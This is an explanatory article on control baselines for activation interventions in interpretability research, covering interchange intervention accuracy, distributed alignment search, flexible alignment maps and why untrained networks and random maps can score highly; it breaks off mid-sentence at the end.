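# Control Baselines for Expressive Activation Interventions

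## What does it mean for an intervention to find a variable in a network?

In an activation intervention, researchers run a neural network on an input, overwrite some of the numbers it has computed partway through, let the run continue and record the output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually use it to test a guess about some intermediate quantity. For example, they might guess that a network that compares two pairs of objects first computes whether the left pair matches. If the guess is right, overwriting the numbers that store that fact should change the output in a predictable way.

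Many of these experiments intervene on the network through a trainable function, because researchers don't know in advance where the variable is represented or in what form. An intervention is expressive when that function is flexible enough to produce the predicted outputs while relying little on the network's own computation. Control baselines are extra experiments that measure how much of the result comes from the function rather than the network.

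Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the resulting list on. That list is the layer's activation, and each entry in it is the value of one neuron. Training adjusts the weights, while an intervention experiment freezes them and changes only the activations.

The guess is an algorithm, written as a small causal model with inputs, an output, named intermediate variables, and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the general theory of when such a model counts as a faithful simplification of a network.

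A standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to study relational reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is four objects, and the correct output is (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for the task computes two intermediate variables, left equality and right equality, and then compares them. Another computes only left equality and does the rest in one final step. A third copies the first object into a variable and does all the comparisons in the final step. All three give the right answer on every input, so checking a network's outputs can't show which one it follows. Interventions might, because each algorithm has a different set of intermediate variables to overwrite.

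### A swap worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network for this task that is small enough to run with pencil and paper. A slightly adapted version goes as follows. Each object is a single bit, and the first layer has four neurons:

$$h = \big(\max(0, x_1 - x_2),\ \max(0, x_2 - x_1),\ \max(0, x_3 - x_4),\ \max(0, x_4 - x_3)\big)$$

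The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the left pair matches, and the last two are both zero exactly when the right pair does. Let $a$ be the sum of the first two and $b$ the sum of the last two. The remaining layers compute the score $|a - b| - 0.99(a + b)$, and the network answers false if the score is above zero and true otherwise.

In this example, the base input, whose run the researcher will alter, is 1, 0, 1, 0, so both pairs are unequal. The activation is (1, 0, 1, 0), so $a = b = 1$, the score is −1.98 and the answer is true. The source input, which supplies the replacement value, is 1, 1, 0, 0, so its left pair matches. Its activation is all zeros, and its answer is also true.

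In the algorithm, giving the base run the source's value of left equality makes one pair equal and the other unequal, so the output must change to false. The corresponding intervention in the network replaces the first two neurons of the base activation with the source's. The activation becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), so $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and the score is 0.01. The network therefore outputs false, which matches the algorithm.

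| Run | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | First-layer activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 0) | no | no | (1, 0, 1, 0) | true |
| Source (1, 1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | (0, 0, 0, 0) | true |
| Base with the source's left equality | yes | no | (0, 0, 1, 0) | false |

Replacing part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation is called an interchange intervention. This pair of inputs makes a good test because the network outputs true for both, so the output stays true if we leave the base activation alone or copy over the whole source activation. The output becomes false only if the swap copies the source's state for the left pair but not for the right pair.

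Success on one pair is still weak evidence. Suppose the proposal were that the first neuron alone stores left equality. It would pass on the pair above, since replacing that neuron also gives (0, 0, 1, 0). But if the base is changed to 0, 1, 1, 0, the first neuron is zero in both runs, so the swap does nothing and the network outputs true where the algorithm outputs false.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Over all 256 combinations of base and source in this small network, swapping the first two neurons together scores 100%. Swapping only the first neuron scores 69%, but swapping nothing at all scores 50%. This floor depends on the task, and an IIA figure is hard to interpret without it.

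### Why a map comes before the swap

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, because gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, tends to spread a quantity over many neurons and to use each neuron for several quantities. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with an example that needs only two neurons in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

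Their toy network computes "p and q" from two bits. Its first layer rotates the pair of bits by 20 degrees, and the output is true if the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. The activation is (−0.34, 0.94) when p is false and q is true, and (0.60, 1.28) when both are true. Suppose the first input is the base and the second is the source. If the algorithm takes p from the source, both of its inputs are true and it outputs true. But if the network takes its first neuron from the source, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so it outputs false. The first neuron alone therefore does not match p, but the network may still have a variable for p.

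If we rotate both activations back by 20 degrees, however, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate, 0, with 1 and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the output is true. The network did contain the variable, but in the rotated coordinates rather than in those of individual neurons.

An alignment map generalizes that rotation. It is an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses an activation so that some of its coordinates stand for a variable. Write $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activations at the chosen layer, $m$ for a list of ones and zeros that marks the variable's coordinates, $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g$ for the rest of the network. The interchange intervention is then

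$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(m \odot \phi(h_s) + (1 - m) \odot \phi(h_b)\big), \qquad \text{output} = g(h')$$

The intervention applies the map to the base and source activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, applies the inverse map, and continues the run. If the algorithm has two variables, each gets a separate block of coordinates. A joint intervention sets both blocks at once, each from its own source input.

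Because the alignment map $\phi$ is invertible, $h'$ equals $h_b$ whenever the base and source are the same input, whatever function $\phi$ is. The map therefore cannot change the network's ordinary behaviour. It can affect the result only when the two inputs differ, which happens only in the experiment.

### Training the map

Nobody hands the researcher the 20 degrees. Geiger and colleagues' method for finding a suitable map, distributed alignment search (DAS), treats the problem as one of training:

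1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates of the mapped activation each variable gets.
2. Draw a base and a source at random. Run the algorithm on both, swap the variable inside the algorithm, and keep the output it then gives. This counterfactual output is the training label, $y^*$.
3. Run the frozen network on the same two inputs, carry out the swap through the current map, and read off the probability that the network now assigns to $y^*$.
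4. Adjust the map's parameters so as to raise that probability, leaving every weight of the network alone. Repeat with new pairs.

The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy loss familiar from training classifiers,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(x_b,\, x_s)} \log p_\phi\big(y^* \mid x_b, x_s\big)$$

where $p_\phi$ is the network's output probability after a swap through $\phi$.

The loss contains no term for the variable itself, and the researcher never labels an activation as one where left equality is true. The loss depends only on whether the final output agrees with $y^*$. Because $y^*$ comes from the algorithm, not the network, the label in the pencil-and-paper example was "false" before anyone had run the network.

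Geiger and colleagues built 640,000 such examples for each algorithm they tested on hierarchical equality. The examples are meant to locate a variable, but they also pair inputs with correct answers for a version of the equality task. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss either by locating the variable or by training the intervention to solve the task itself. A two-dimensional rotation has very little capacity to learn the task, but a large trainable function has plenty.

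With rotations, the original results did distinguish between hypotheses. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the algorithm with both equality variables reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the learned rotation reached 0.73 when rounded to the nearest arrangement of individual neurons. At the third layer, the algorithm with both equality variables fell to 0.50, which is chance. The algorithm that stores only the first object stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 at every layer. The search's successes are informative because it can fail, and did fail at some layers and for some hypotheses. However, these scores were measured on the map's own training data and are the best of three runs.

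### How much freedom the map gets

The formula for the intervention works with any invertible map, and most of the later dispute is about which class of maps to allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three increasingly flexible classes.

The most restrictive map is the identity, $\phi(h) = h$. Its coordinates are the neurons themselves, so the search only chooses which neurons to assign to a variable. Sutter and colleagues do this greedily, adding one neuron at a time. Success means that the variable is encoded in its own set of neurons, as in the handmade equality network.

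The next class is orthogonal maps, $\phi(h) = Wh$, where the matrix $W$ rotates (and possibly reflects) the activation without stretching it. Each new coordinate is a fixed weighted sum of neurons, which corresponds to a direction in activation space. For a layer of 16 neurons, the map has 120 free parameters. Using this class means assuming the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks store concepts in directions or flat subspaces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a somewhat looser class that allows any invertible matrix, so the map can stretch and shear as well as rotate.

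The freest class consists of invertible neural networks, and the usual choice is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Its trick is to split the activation into two halves, $u$ and $v$, and to update them in turn:

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u')$$

Here $F$ and $G$ are ordinary small networks that need not be invertible. Given $u'$ and $v'$, one can compute $v = v' - G(u')$ and then $u = u' - F(v)$. Stacking such layers, or widening $F$ and $G$, can make the map arbitrarily flexible while keeping an exact inverse. Sutter and colleagues stacked ten layers for their main equality experiments. The 2023 paper had already noted that DAS remains well defined for non-linear maps, provided they are invertible and differentiable.

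More flexible interventions are useful because a rotation can miss a variable that is there. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) to repeat a list of symbols. The two smallest networks got at least 95% of the lists exactly right, so they must have stored the symbols. Yet swaps through a trained rotation succeeded 0% of the time, while an intervention that distinguished positions by magnitude instead of direction succeeded 83% and 87% of the time.

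The case is less clear for large language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no example in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Two papers from 2026 do report a good deal of curvature in model representations. *The Shape of Beliefs* finds that purely linear descriptions of a concept are often inadequate, even where a linear readout works locally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that pushing an activation along a straight line takes it through regions the network's own activations never occupy and produces unnatural outputs, and that following a fitted curve avoids both problems.

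This does not prove that interchange interventions need non-linear maps. An interchange intervention copies a value that the network produced on another input instead of moving along a line, and a curved set of values may still lie inside a small flat subspace that a rotation can isolate. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives an example. A language model's running count of characters has a curved geometry, yet intervening within a six-dimensional linear subspace is enough to change where the model breaks the line. Rotations fail when several variables share the same directions, as they do in the small recurrent networks. How often that happens in large models is unknown, and researchers cannot find out using rotations alone.

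### Two readings of a high IIA

Suppose a search over some class of maps finds one with an IIA of 0.99 for left equality. Ideally, this would mean that the network computes whether the left pair matches, stores the result in the coordinates the map exposes, and uses it in later layers. The map would then be a change of viewpoint, like the 20-degree rotation.

The other reading is that the map supplied the behaviour. The activation may encode only the four objects, in some scrambled form. A flexible $\phi$ can compare the first two objects itself and put the result in the designated coordinates. Its inverse can then turn the altered coordinates into whatever activation makes the later layers output the label. The network only has to encode its input and be able to output "true" and "false". Sutter and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and with no restriction on the map, a perfect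 map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task.

IIA does not distinguish the two readings, since both predict the same outputs on the same pairs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful, even when the map is linear.

The 2023 paper also contains an intermediate case. Geiger and colleagues examined a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. They found a subspace that behaved as a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. A further rotation inside that subspace then isolated the identity of one of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So the subspace held the two words, and later layers computed the relation between them. The same check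 on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.51, which is chance level and good evidence that the network represented equality as a separate quantity. The map did not compute the relation itself in either experiment, yet the two networks produced the same perfect score with different internal arrangements.

Geiger, Harding and Icard partly agree with the view that any map giving perfect control is an explanation, however contrived the map is. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable map exists, since the map lets one steer the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untried inputs, and a gerrymandered map is unlikely to do that. This distinction seems right, because it replaces a dispute over the word "implements" with something one can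 measure.

If the variable belongs to the network, the same search should do badly on an untrained network of the same architecture, which has not learned the variable. It should also do badly when the researcher replaces the algorithm's outputs with an arbitrary labelling that the network had no reason to compute. A fairly simple map should be enough, and it should keep working on inputs and combinations of variables that were absent from its training. If the map itself supplies the variable, the search should succeed in both of these controls, need a complicated map, and lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs and combinations.

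These signs can disagree, and they do not all bear on the same claim. For instance, if a search also succeeds on an untrained network, we should expect it to give a high IIA on the trained network whether or not that network has the variable. Success on the untrained network is therefore not evidence that the trained network lacks the variable.

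## How can a flexible map succeed where there is no variable to find?

The proof that some perfect map always exists works by building one. Building one by hand for a network with only four inputs shows which part of the experiment computes the variable.

### A map built by hand

Suppose the input is two bits and the task is to output the first. The activation has two neurons, $h = (x_1, x_2)$, and the rest of the network outputs true if the first neuron is above 0.5. The second neuron doesn't affect the output.

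The algorithm to test first computes a variable $v$, which is 1 if the two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. It then outputs true if $v = x_2$. Its output equals the first bit in all four cases, so the algorithm and the network agree on every input. But the network doesn't compute equality, since its output doesn't depend on the second bit.

An alignment map can still score 100%. Suppose the map sends each activation to the pair $(v, k)$, where $k$ is the input's number from 1 to 4. The intervention swaps only $v$.

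| Input | Activation | Mapped to $(v, k)$ | Network's output | Pair after $v$ changes | Output the algorithm requires | Where the inverse map sends the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | false | (0, 1) | true | (2, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | false | (1, 2) | true | (2, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | true | (1, 3) | false | (−1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | true | (0, 4) | false | (−1, 1) |

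If the base and source have the same $v$, the swap does nothing, and the algorithm's output doesn't change either. If they differ, the swap creates a pair that no input produces. The inverse map can send that pair to any unused activation, so we pick one that gives the required output. All 16 combinations of base and source then give the correct output. The table fixes the map at only eight points, and a smooth invertible map of the plane can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size, so some such map fits the table.

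The forward map does the comparing, because nothing in the network represents $v$ until the map writes it into the first coordinate. The inverse map then carries out the algorithm's second step by comparing $v$ with $x_2$ and setting the first neuron to 2 or −1 accordingly. The network contributes only four distinguishable points and a threshold. These are enough for other algorithms too; if the variable were "both bits are 1", we would only need to change some entries in the table.

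No linear map can do this for the same network. Under a linear map, the swap changes the base's first neuron by an amount that depends linearly on the difference between source and base. When the base is 0, 0, the sources 0, 1 and 1, 0 must each raise the first neuron above 0.5. The source 1, 1 differs from the base by the sum of those two sources' differences, so it raises the neuron above 1 and the network outputs true, but the algorithm requires false. A search restricted to linear maps would therefore correctly reject equality here, although *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, shows that linear maps can find spurious variables in other networks.

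### The general theorem

Theorem 1 in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* extends this to any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions. It states that there are invertible maps, one per layer, under which the network's output matches the algorithm's after every interchange intervention. This includes joint interventions and interventions whose source run was itself altered, but not setting a variable to a value that no such run produces.

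The proof's map differs from the table's only in that it writes a number identifying the whole activation into every coordinate, rather than writing $v$ into one. Our four inputs would go to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Swapping the first coordinate then gives a pair such as (3, 1), which identifies both the source and the base. The pair therefore determines the output the algorithm would give, and the inverse map sends it to an unused activation with that output. If the algorithm has variables at several depths, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses a spare coordinate in each layer to carry the earlier values forward.

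The five assumptions supply what this construction needs:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, even if the list never ended. Activations form a continuum, so a countable set of inputs always leaves unused ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that this holds for text and for digital images but not for every network. Their own equality network takes real numbers as inputs, which are uncountable in theory, although a computer can represent only finitely many of them.

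2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, a property called injectivity. Otherwise the map couldn't tell which input it was dealing with. Sutter and colleagues accept that layers can violate this, for example by setting negative values to zero or by narrowing the activation, but they think it is close to true in practice.

3. Every output is reachable from every layer: for each possible output, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network choose it without a tie. Because networks are continuous, nearby activations give the same output, so there is an unlimited supply. The assumption can fail in language models whose final layer has too few dimensions to rank every word first, a problem known as the softmax bottleneck. Sutter and colleagues say that in practice language models still seem able to produce every output.

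4. The network has room for the algorithm. There must be a neuron for each variable, in layers that respect the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare neuron per layer. They expect this to hold for most reasonable algorithms, given the size of current networks.

5. The network solves the task on every input. They consider this reasonable because researchers would rarely look for an algorithm in a network that gets the task wrong. The theorem also needs it, since the map and its inverse cancel when the base and source are the same input, leaving the network's own answer.

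Injectivity has the most evidence. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture of most language models, is injective with probability 1 when its weights are random. With all the other weights fixed, two inputs can produce the same activations only if the remaining weight takes an exact value, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution. The proof ignores rounding in computer arithmetic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the claim for language models more generally, and notes that the earlier proof covers only random initialization and only a layer's activations at all word positions taken together. Sutter and colleagues also tested the small equality network, which isn't a transformer, by running 1,280,000 random inputs through it and repeating this with ten random seeds. They found no two inputs with the same activation.

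None of the five assumptions requires the network to compute the algorithm's variables. The second comes closest, but it only requires the network not to lose information about its input, so a network that copied its input forward unchanged would satisfy it.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that simple accounts of what it means to implement a computation are trivial, because with few limits on the mapping, one can match a physical system's states to almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, read Theorem 1 as a stronger triviality argument, because it shows that every network implements every algorithm even under Chalmers's causal requirement. They also see the proof as a recipe for controlling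 a network, at least in principle, in terms of any algorithm one chooses.

### Existence is not learnability

The theorem describes a lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues call "a form of extreme overfitting". The theorem doesn't prove that gradient descent would find this map, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. The map in the proof need not be continuous, whereas distributed alignment search trains a differentiable one.

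One of their experiments shows how wide this gap can be. They used a reversible network as the map and tried to align the equality network with the algorithm that stores only the first object. With 1,280,000 training examples, IIA never rose above 0.55, even on the training set. With 1,000 examples, it exceeded 0.99 on the training set, apparently because the map had enough capacity to memorize the smaller set but not the larger one.

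Distances between activations suggest a reason. To recover the first object, the map must separate inputs that share the same values for both equality variables, and the network pushes such inputs close together. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, around 45 times closer than the closest pair whose equality values differed. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about 2. The information was still there, but the differences were so small that a trained map would struggle to resolve them.

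This is only partly reassuring for anyone using flexible maps. A search can fail even where, by the theorem's reasoning, a perfect map should exist. But in other experiments the learned maps worked on unseen test examples, which a pure lookup table could not do, and Sutter and colleagues leave open why they generalize. A map that has learned a general rule, such as how to compare two objects, would do as well on new examples of the same kind as a map that exposes a real variable, so a test set drawn in the same way as the training set can't distinguish them.

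Sutter and colleagues also obtained high scores on untrained networks. The fifth assumption requires that the network solve the task, and an untrained network doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. These scores are therefore additional evidence rather than an illustration of the theorem.

Still, the construction shows why errors on the task need not lower IIA much. Suppose the network in our example kept its four inputs distinct and could produce both outputs, but answered only two of the four inputs correctly. The proof's version of the map can make all 12 combinations of different inputs give the right output. In the other four combinations, base and source are identical, so the result depends on the network's own answers, two of which are right. The best possible IIA is thus 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. In general, with $n$ equally likely inputs and an error rate of $e$, the best possible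 IIA is $1 - e/n$. With a million inputs, a network that guesses at random between the two outputs could in principle score 99.99995%.

### What can raise a score besides a real variable

Unbalanced labels are the simplest cause. Sutter and colleagues also used a task with six objects, where the answer is true if (x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6). One algorithm stores the two bracketed conditions as variables. If each of the three equalities held independently half the time, replacing the first variable would change the output in only a quarter of cases, so an intervention that did nothing would score 75%. They avoided this by choosing input pairs so that the output changes half the time. Where such balancing isn't possible, researchers should report the IIA alongside the scores for doing nothing and for always giving the most common label. The random-map control adds a baseline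 for the particular layer and number of coordinates, because it makes the same swaps in the trained network through an untrained map.

A flexible map can also score well by using information that any injective network preserves. In the four-input example, the activation contains the second bit although the network never uses it, and a flexible map can compute any function of the two bits. The random-initialization control checks for this by repeating the search on an untrained network, which can preserve its input just as well.

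The map can also succeed through its own computation, as in the example, where it did all of the comparing. A control task measures this by having the map reproduce arbitrary labels, and selectivity is the real score minus the control score. Codelength addresses the same problem by counting the bits needed to describe what the map has learned. A lookup table would take many bits to describe, and it would also fail on held-out counterfactuals because it has no entries for them. A map that has learned a compact general rule is harder to detect, since it may take few bits to describe and may also work on new inputs.

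Finally, the map may succeed by steering output directions. Our inverse map could produce either answer by moving the first neuron, whatever the reason for the change. Researchers can test for this with a control task that has the same outputs but a nonsensical connection to the input. If the map can make an unrelated property of the input control the output, researchers learn little about the network from controlling the output. They can also delete the chosen direction during ordinary runs and see whether the network's answers get worse.

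Checking whether the altered activations look normal would catch some spurious maps, but not all. It would catch the map in the table, because values of 2 and −1 never occur in ordinary runs of our network. But if we use $x_2$ instead of $k$ as the second coordinate, the score is still 100%, and every altered activation is one that the network produces on some ordinary input.

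## What does the same search find in a randomly initialized network?

The random-initialization control repeats the search on an untrained network. The researcher gives a second network with the same architecture fresh random weights, freezes them, and trains a new alignment map on it. Everything else stays the same: the layer, the class of maps, the number of coordinates per variable, the base and source pairs, the number of training steps and the number of random seeds. The labels also stay the same because the algorithm supplies them. The control score is the new map's IIA on test pairs.

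A randomly initialized network can't do the task, and its later layers haven't learned to use any variable. If the search still reaches a high IIA in this network, the map must have supplied most of what the algorithm requires.

### An untrained network is not an empty one

Random weights usually meet the two conditions that a flexible map depends on most, injectivity and reachable outputs.

The small equality network shows why. Sutter and colleagues define its first-layer activation as $W_0 x$, where $x$ is the list of 16 input numbers and $W_0$ is a 16-by-16 matrix. A random matrix of this kind is invertible with probability 1, so the activation contains the whole input in scrambled form. The remaining layers compute an arbitrary fixed function with two possible outputs. If both outputs occur, the map only has to move each activation to the correct side of the boundary between them.

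An untrained network may keep its inputs further apart than a trained one, because it has not learned to give similar representations to inputs that share the same equality values.

### Rotations and flexible maps on the equality task

Geiger and colleagues ran an early version of this control with rotations in their 2023 paper. They took untrained networks that scored 50% on hierarchical equality, kept the input at 16 numbers, and varied the number of neurons per layer. The search could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it could when the layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input.

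They had predicted this, reasoning that more neurons give the search more random structure to look through, and they concluded that the method "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The small networks support that conclusion better than the wide ones do. A very wide random layer computes thousands of different non-linear functions of the same 16 numbers, and a rotation can combine whichever of them are useful. Even a linear map also has many free parameters in a large model, since a rotation of a layer of $d$ neurons has $d(d-1)/2$ of them, which is 120 for 16 neurons but about 8.4 million for 4,096.

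Sutter and colleagues instead kept the network small and enlarged the map. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions for up to 50 passes, stopping early if the result no longer improved, and scored it on 10,000 new ones. A third of the interventions replaced left equality, a third right equality and a third both. Each equality held half the time, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%.

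On the first layer of the untrained three-layer network, with eight coordinates per variable, their most complex map exceeded 80% IIA. This is the best result of five seeds, but it was measured on unseen examples, so the map had not simply memorized its training pairs. By that layer the network had only mixed the input linearly, and the later layers had not been trained to compare anything, so the map must have learned most of the comparison itself. Geiger and colleagues' rotations failed on small untrained networks with the same task, so the extra score comes from the map's flexibility.

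Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search at successive points in the network's training. The most complex map did well from the start, while simpler maps improved gradually as training reduced the complexity a map needed to succeed.

In untrained networks, the search worked better on later layers, whereas in trained networks rotations work best on the first layer. A likely reason is that a later intervention has fewer random layers between it and the output, which makes the output easier to steer. Because results differ by layer, a control run on one layer can't substitute for a control run on another.

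During the first half of training, some maps, especially in the third layer, partly aligned the network with the algorithm that stores only the first object. This alignment weakened in the second half because training had made the first object harder for the map to recover.

The effect also appears on tasks other than hierarchical equality. On the task with six objects, untrained networks often reached an IIA above 0.8 with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues note that *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of intervention methods on linguistic tasks, also found above-chance results in untrained models.

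### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The more striking results come from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated. If the first name is repeated, the algorithm outputs the second, and vice versa. Replacing the variable's value with its value from a source sentence that repeats the name in the other position should therefore make the model answer with the other name from the base sentence.

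Each intervention was on the middle layer of a model with 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters and swapped half of the coordinates. Only the two larger models learn the task when trained, but the non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on untrained models of all four sizes.

No activation in an untrained model represents a name in any useful sense, so the map has to learn both how the random layers encode each name and which activation makes the remaining layers output it. That would explain why the search failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on the untrained 410-million-parameter model with names absent from the map's training.

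For the 410-million-parameter model, they also varied the depth of the map and tracked IIA over training. The model starts to get the task right at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA over the course of the model's training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and comes close to perfect only at the end |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
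| RevNet with 4 layers | Close to perfect for much of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 8 layers | Close to perfect at every step, including before training |

A reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model had the variable before it had learned anything, whereas one who saw only the top row would conclude that the variable appears along with the ability. The linear curve is more believable, and Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to agree but can't justify the preference formally. They also point out that the linear map's IIA is sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may be learning part of the task too.

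The dip at step 1,000 may occur because language models go through an early phase of predicting words mainly by overall frequency. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions at that point depend little on context, including the activations that the map is meant to alter.

The fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models even gave a lower IIA than the same models before training. Sutter and colleagues suspect a known problem of small language models, whose activations crowd into a narrow range of directions late in training. The information might still be present but too compressed for the map to use. They did not test this explanation. Poor optimization of the map is another possibility, since these two models also needed 64-bit arithmetic and a tenfold higher learning rate for the searches to converge.

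A search may fail only because training stopped too early. For one of these maps, on the untrained 31-million model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. The full run, two passes over a million interventions in batches of 256, takes about 7,800 steps. A researcher who stopped at step 6,000 would have reported that the search fails on an untrained network, and would have taken later success on a trained one as evidence of a variable.

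The search can also fail on trained networks. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. One model never learned the task. Another learned it, but the search found no good map, probably because they had not tuned the map's training enough. The other three runs gave perfect alignment.

### The Alpaca calibration

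Two years earlier, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had tried both kinds of control on a much larger model in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two given prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms. The first checks the amount against the lower price and stores the result, the second stores a check against each price, the third stores the midpoint of the price range, and the fourth stores the range itself. They used rotations as their maps, and the search also learned how many coordinates each variable needed.

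The best IIA was 0.90 for the lower-price check and 0.86 for both checks, compared with 0.70 for the midpoint and 0.72 for the range. Reviewers asked whether these numbers were well calibrated, so Wu and colleagues ran a random-map control, which replaced the learned rotation with a random one. At one word position in layer 10, IIA for the algorithm with both checks fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

Some algebra shows why a random rotation does so badly. Suppose the swap covers a fraction $f$ of the coordinates. A random rotation favours no direction, so averaged over rotations the altered activation is

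$$\mathbb{E}[h'] = h_b + f\,(h_s - h_b)$$

The swap moves the base activation only a fraction $f$ of the way towards the source. Wu and colleagues found that a variable typically needed 5–10% of the coordinates. A move this small usually won't change the answer, so the random map scores about as well as doing nothing.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the search finds substantial structure in Alpaca compared with the random baseline. But a trained map would beat a random one whether training had located a variable or taught the map the task. The random-map control shows that training the map mattered, but it can't separate these two explanations. To do that, they needed an untrained network.

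They therefore ran the search on the first layer of a randomly initialized LLaMA. Depending on the word position, IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, while always guessing the most common label would score 66%. At the better positions, the search had found a way to make the model output "yes" or "no", but not to choose correctly between them. The search could just as well make the model output "dog" or "give". The map's score fell to 0% in all their tests with altered prompts and when they moved it to an untrained LLaMA with a different random seed.

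In light of the Pythia results, this result seems specific to rotations on one layer of one model, although it looked reassuring at the time. Sutter and colleagues' largest model is about a seventeenth the size of LLaMA, so their experiments don't show how a non-linear map would perform on an untrained network that large.

### Putting the scores on one scale

An IIA of 0.72 for the price range sounds respectable until one learns that a random map scores about 0.60. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, correct for this by rescaling:

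$$\text{normalized IIA} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Their baseline is the accuracy without any intervention. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, 1 means a perfect match, and a negative score means the intervention lowered accuracy. The same formula works with other baselines.

| Search | IIA | Baseline | Normalized IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, lower-price check | 0.90 | 0.50 (random map) | 0.80 |
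| Alpaca, both checks | 0.86 | 0.50 (random map) | 0.72 |
| Alpaca, price range | 0.72 | 0.60 (random map) | 0.30 |
| Alpaca, midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 (random map) | 0.25 |
| Alpaca, both checks, one position in layer 10 | 0.83 | 0.53 (random map) | 0.64 |
| Untrained LLaMA, best position | 0.69 | 0.66 (commonest label) | 0.09 |
| Untrained LLaMA, worst position | 0.00 | 0.66 (commonest label) | −1.94 |
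| Untrained equality network, most complex map | above 0.80 | 0.50 (doing nothing) | above 0.60 |
| Untrained Pythia, non-linear map | 1.00 | any | 1.00 |

Rescaling separates the four Alpaca hypotheses more clearly. The lower-price check scores 0.18 higher than the price range in raw IIA and 0.50 higher after normalization. Rescaling doesn't fix the problem with the Pythia result, because a perfect score doesn't change under any baseline.

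The choice of baseline can affect the result as much as the data does. With the baselines in the table, Alpaca's 0.83 and the untrained model's 0.69 become 0.64 and 0.09, a gap of 0.55. Using a baseline of 0.66 for both models reduces the gap to 0.41, and using 0.53 reduces it to 0.30. The two searches also used different layers, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of training.

Wu and colleagues coloured their charts using another variant, which replaces the upper limit of 1 with the model's task accuracy. This makes some allowance for a model that gets 15% of the questions wrong. But IIA can exceed task accuracy, as it did for the lower-price check, and the rescaled score then rises above 1. Keeping 1 as the limit and reporting task accuracy separately is easier to interpret.

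### What a gap between the two networks shows

The control bears on the trained network through a likelihood ratio. Seeing a high IIA should multiply the odds that the network has the variable by

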